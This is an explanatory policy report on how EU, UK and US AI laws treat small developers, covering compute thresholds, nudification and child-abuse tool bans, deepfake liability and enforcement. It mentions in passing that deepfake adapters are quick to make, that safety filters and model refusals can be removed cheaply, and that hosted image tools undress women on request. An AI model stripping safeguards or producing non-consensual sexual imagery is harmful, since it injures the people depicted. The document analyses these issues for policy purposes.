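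The developer of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities, give information to those who build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Under the act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can also place a model trained with less computation in this category if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

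The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Someone who modifies another developer's model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Even then, they have to document only their own changes and new data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the original figure is unpublished, the limit is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*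 (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to exceed the limit.

### How far below the thresholds a hobbyist falls

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter, or weight, for each token: about two to make the prediction and about four to correct the error. Training an adapter takes roughly a third less because the original weights stay fixed.

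A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens uses about 6 × 8 billion × 100 million, or 4.8 × 10¹⁸, operations. If the base model's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the original run took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

| Training run or threshold | Operations | Compared with the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's fine-tune | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
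| EU general-purpose model | 10²³ | 21,000 times |
| One third of this base model's training | 2.4 × 10²³ | 50,000 times |
| EU systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 2.1 million times |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 21 million times |

A high-end processor might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rent for $3 an hour. At that rate, the fine-tune takes a little over three hours and costs about $10. To exceed a third of the computing used to train the original model, the hobbyist would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would take the same processor 19 years and cost about $500,000. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost over $200 million.

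Some groups that train models from scratch also stay below the lowest threshold. The main models in EleutherAI's Deep Ignorance project each have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Training each one took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model.

### Open-source and free releases in the EU

A small group that crosses 10²³ operations can still avoid some duties by releasing its model as open source. It then doesn't have to write the documentation for authorities and other developers or appoint an EU representative, but it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The exemption requires public weights and a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. It doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

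Developers lose the exemption if they make money from access to the model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, this includes charging for commercial use and collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data is used only for security. A developer who requires names for access only to keep out abusers should therefore keep the exemption, but could lose it by also using the names for marketing.

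The AI Act may not apply to many hobbyists, because it covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). That probably includes a startup that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service, but not a student who uploads a model for fun. Creators who accept tips or commissions, as some on Civitai do, are harder to classify.

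The act also has rules for AI systems, meaning working tools such as chatbots or image generators. Open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the act's bans or transparency rules. One transparency rule requires makers of generative systems to put a machine-readable mark on the systems' output. This rule can apply to a small developer's open-source tool, although users who have the code may be able to remove the mark.

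EU legislators amended the act in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). It kept the 10²⁵ threshold and the open-source exemptions and added the ban on sexual deepfake tools.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. Only these large developers face the act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

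SB 53 is less clear than the EU rules about people who modify models. It counts the computing power used for both the original training run and later changes to an earlier model. If a company published the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hobbyist who fine-tuned it might count as a frontier developer on a literal reading of the law. The legislature probably didn't intend this, and the hobbyist would not face the civil penalties. The EU rules avoid the problem by comparing the computing power used for the modification with that used for the original model.

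New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The New York act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither state's law requires prosecutors to show that a developer meant to cause harm.

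### Attempts to override state law

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In September Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft. Stan's *Senate AI bill would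 let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that this draft would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

If Congress passed either draft, small developers would gain little from the end of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which hardly affect them. The override could matter more to them if it also removed state laws that apply to developers of any size, such as the Arkansas law on image generators without reasonable safeguards. Whether it did would depend on how Congress defined a law about AI development and which exceptions it allowed for protecting children or preventing abuse.

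### Tools for making child abuse images

Under the United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act 2026, it is an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence applies equally to individuals and companies, and prosecutors don't have to show that anyone used the tool.

The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do. An adapter trained on abuse images would be a clear case, while an ordinary image model that a stranger later misuses should fall outside the offence. Combinations are harder to judge. A user could combine an adapter that makes people look younger with one that produces adult pornography to make abuse images that neither creator intended. Evidence like the training pictures, sample prompts and messages about the tool would then be important.

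The offence is too new to have produced many cases. The best-known British conviction came under older laws. In October 2024, a court jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years for crimes that included using software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. Prosecutors charged him over what he did with the software.

Under these laws, a developer who tests whether their own model will produce child abuse images may also commit a crime if it does. EU law allows testing where national law provides a defence. The British government said in November 2025 that it would let approved organisations carry out such tests, but an individual developer is unlikely to be approved. Removing pictures of children or pornography from the training data is therefore a safer precaution than testing the finished model.

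### The EU ban on nudification tools

A nudification or "nudify" tool turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image. The EU ban on these tools began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission had not proposed the ban. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version during negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

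The ban covers systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by supplying a system intended for this purpose. A provider can also break it without any such intention, if two conditions are both true:

1. The system can produce the material predictably and repeatedly, without significant technical modification.
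2. The provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

The explanatory text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) gives examples of these measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Providers have to consider foreseeable ways around them, so a filter as easy to switch off as the first Stable Diffusion's would probably not be enough on its own. If people get around the safeguards, the provider's response has to be reasonable given how it released the system, and the text specifically mentions open-source releases.

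An adapter made to undress people would fail the first test, if the ban covers adapters. An adapter trained to depict an actress might fail the second if it readily produced nudes of her, even if all its sample images were work-safe. To lawfully offer a tool for making sexual images of real people, a developer must distribute it in a way that reliably collects and proves each person's consent. A hosted service could try to do this, but a developer who releases a downloadable file can't check whose photograph a user has chosen.

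The ban applies to AI systems, and it is unclear whether publishing weights alone can break it. The AI Act's original explanatory text describes a model as one component of a system, which also needs parts such as a user interface. A hobbyist who publishes a complete image-editing app is clearly at more risk than one who uploads an adapter file. But the mention of open-source releases and of safeguards built into training suggests legislators expected the ban to affect some downloadable models.

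The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). In the October 2026 policy brief *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues asked for the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

Another gap is that the ban on using such a system applies only to "deployers", a term that excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A teenager who uses one at home to make nude images of a classmate is therefore probably outside the AI Act, though not outside criminal law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing such images.

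Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*. For small companies, the AI Act uses whichever limit is lower. A one-person business with a turnover of €50,000 would therefore face a maximum of €3,500, which may be less than a popular nudify tool earns in a month. An order to withdraw the tool could matter more than the fine. The ban took effect too recently to have an enforcement record.

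### Action against nudify tools in the United States

San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024 under California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful business practices whether or not the business intended harm. In June 2025 one operator, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and stop running such sites. By then ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked users in California.

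California has since made it easier to act against those who help with non-consensual sexual deepfakes. AB 621, in force since January 2026, lets people sue anyone who knowingly facilitates them or recklessly helps to make them. A company that keeps a deepfake pornography site running for more than 30 days after receiving evidence about it is presumed to be acting knowingly. The law could affect a web host or payment company, and perhaps a developer who provides continuing technical support. It would be harder to use against someone who uploaded a general model and had no further contact with the site.

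Texas requires much stronger proof against a developer. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The state attorney general enforces it. A developer who can point to any genuine second use has a good defence, so the law covers a dedicated nudify app but is unlikely to apply to a base model. Arkansas's test of reasonable safeguards is closer to the EU approach.

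### The Take It Down Act

The criminal part of the US Take It Down Act of May 2025 applies to anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate image online, real or AI-generated, without the consent of the person shown. For an AI-generated image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor.

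The act's other part applies to websites and apps where users post content. Since 19 May 2026, they have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove a reported image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't comply.

In April 2026 the Justice Department announced the first conviction under the law's criminal provisions. James Strahler, an Ohio man, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, publishing sexual deepfakes and other offences.

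The act does little about the release of a model, because a file of weights isn't an image. If an adapter's page on Civitai showed a nude image of a real woman, the creator could be guilty of publishing it, and Civitai would have to remove it on request. Neither rule covers the adapter itself, so users could keep downloading it and making new pictures, each of which the woman would have to find and report separately.

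### What EU law requires of hosts

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to companies that store other people's content, including model hubs. A host is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but can become liable if it learns of the material and fails to act promptly. Hosts often learn of it through a detailed complaint, since they have no general duty to search for illegal content. A host must give people a way to report content, and must explain its decisions to users whose content it removes.

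The act leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws. A host can recognise a nude deepfake fairly easily, but to decide whether an adapter breaks the new ban, it must judge the adapter's purpose and safeguards. The ban should still help, because people can now complain that the tool itself is unlawful. Yokota (2026), in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, treats prevention separately from support for victims, who also need reporting channels and remedies.

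Shultz and colleagues criticise the act for setting no fixed deadline for removal, while US and UK rules now allow 48 hours. They also point out that its strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most sexual deepfakes are on small sites, often outside Europe.

The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, against X, for €120 million. The case concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, so it offers little guidance on model hubs. In July 2026 the Commission was examining allegations about Hugging Face, which are more relevant. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of the nine top image tools on the site would undress a woman when given a plain request. Only 3% of tools had any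 moderation.

### Personal data

European data protection law may apply to an adapter even if nobody uses it to make a sexual image. The law exempts purely personal or household activity, such as keeping an address book. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2003, in a case about a Swedish church volunteer's web page, that the exemption does not cover publishing personal details online for anyone to read.

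The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said in December 2024 that some models contain personal data because their makers designed them to reproduce a particular person, such as a model trained to imitate someone's voice. An adapter trained to reproduce a woman's face seems very similar. Its creator would need a legal basis for using and publishing her data, and she could complain to a regulator or seek compensation. The creator's motives would affect the size of a fine more than whether they broke the law. Regulators have mostly pursued companies, so a claim against a hobbyist is plausible but has little precedent.

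### Negligence and product liability

A victim can also sue for negligence, which in most US states means showing that the developer had a duty to take care, failed to do so and caused the harm, even if unintentionally. The two sides usually argue about whether the developer should have foreseen the misuse. Suppose Ana publishes an adapter of a schoolmate's face, and a stranger uses it to make nude pictures. Ana could argue that the stranger's choice was the real cause, but a court might find that she should have expected this misuse. The case would be much weaker against someone who published an adapter for drawing hairstyles.

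Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product can often be held liable without proof of carelessness. In May 2025 a US judge let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old user. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the service was defective. Character.AI ran the service on its own servers and could change it at any time, so the case offers little guidance on models whose weights users download.

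The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property or data without proving fault. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a hobbyist's free model into its paid app, the company is responsible for defects in the app. A startup that supplies a free model as part of its business may not qualify for the exclusion.

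A licence that disclaims all responsibility gives a developer little protection from a lawsuit by a woman shown in a deepfake, because she never agreed to the licence. The developer's lack of money is more likely to prevent such a lawsuit, since few lawyers will spend years suing a student who could not pay.

### The case for exempting small developers

Compliance costs are hardest on developers with the least money. A company can spread a lawyer's fee over millions of customers, while a volunteer with one model has to pay it alone or give up on releasing the model. If every uploader needed legal advice, the largest companies would face fewer competitors, and more people would depend on their hosted services.

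Regulators would also struggle to use the paperwork. Hugging Face gains more than 2,000 repositories a day. Spending one hour on each would take at least 250 people, and most of their time would go to models that almost nobody downloads.

A rule that treated EleutherAI's unfiltered comparison model as a commercial product might also have stopped a useful research release without making anyone safer.

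The amount of computing used in training is also easy to measure. A developer can estimate it before training begins, without guessing how strangers will use the model. The Commission chose this measure partly for that reason, and said it would keep looking for others that smaller developers could apply easily.

### The case against relying on computing

A computing threshold can miss harmful models that take very little computing to make. Hawkins and colleagues report that someone can make a deepfake adapter in about 15 minutes with 20 pictures and a consumer graphics card. If the card performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is a generous estimate, the total is 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, about a millionth of the EU's lowest threshold. The researchers also cite a survey in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

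The amount of computing used to train a model is a better guide to the risk that it will do something no earlier model could, such as helping a beginner design a weapon. It wasn't meant to identify models that harm one person at a time. The EU has dealt with part of that problem by adding a ban that applies regardless of model size, which seems better than lowering the computing threshold until it also covers adapters for generating hairstyles.

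That solution leaves out modified language models. Someone who removes the refusals from a powerful open model uses a tiny fraction of the computing that trained it, and so has none of the EU's duties for model providers. The modified model isn't a sexual deepfake tool either. The Commission could still classify it as a systemic risk if it matched the most advanced models, but people would already have copies by then.

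The original developer's duties may not help much. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous, because developers share no standard for releasing weights. A duty to test whether refusals survive fine-tuning would therefore be more effective if it applied to the company that trained the base model, which has the money for such tests, than if it applied to the thousands of people who modify it.

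Fixed thresholds also become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched by one that takes 10²⁵ in a little over three years. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust its thresholds, but the Commission could lower them so far that they cover harmless models, or raise them just as smaller models become more dangerous.

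### Anonymous developers and foreign sites

A law can change a release only if the developer expects someone to enforce it. Many uploaders use pseudonyms, and to identify one, an investigator may need records from a host, an email provider and an internet company. Police will seek those records in a case involving child abuse images, but are less likely to do so over a missing summary of training data.

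The AI Act applies to developers who supply models in the EU, wherever they are based. But open-source developers are exempt from appointing an EU representative, so regulators have no local person to contact. Regulators can still go to the model's host, especially if it has offices or customers in Europe.

A foreign fine may achieve little. In October 2025 the British regulator Ofcom fined the US-based forum 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information under the UK's Online Safety Act. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that British law could not override its rights in the United States. Ofcom had more success with Itai Tech, a company that ran a nudify site. The site had already blocked British visitors when Ofcom fined the company £50,000 in November 2025 for lacking age checks.

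Blocking users in one country, such as Britain, protects few victims there, because people elsewhere can still upload a British woman's photograph. Shultz and colleagues therefore want legal duties for search engines, app stores, web hosts, domain registrars and payment companies. Pressure from payment companies had worked on Civitai where earlier rules had not. All these businesses are easier to identify than the people behind a site, and many have to follow the law in every country where they operate.

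In their own study, they searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such material, including about one in six of the women. The count of 50 includes search results for pages that may never have held an image. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from sites that had gone offline, for example after the authorities seized the domain.
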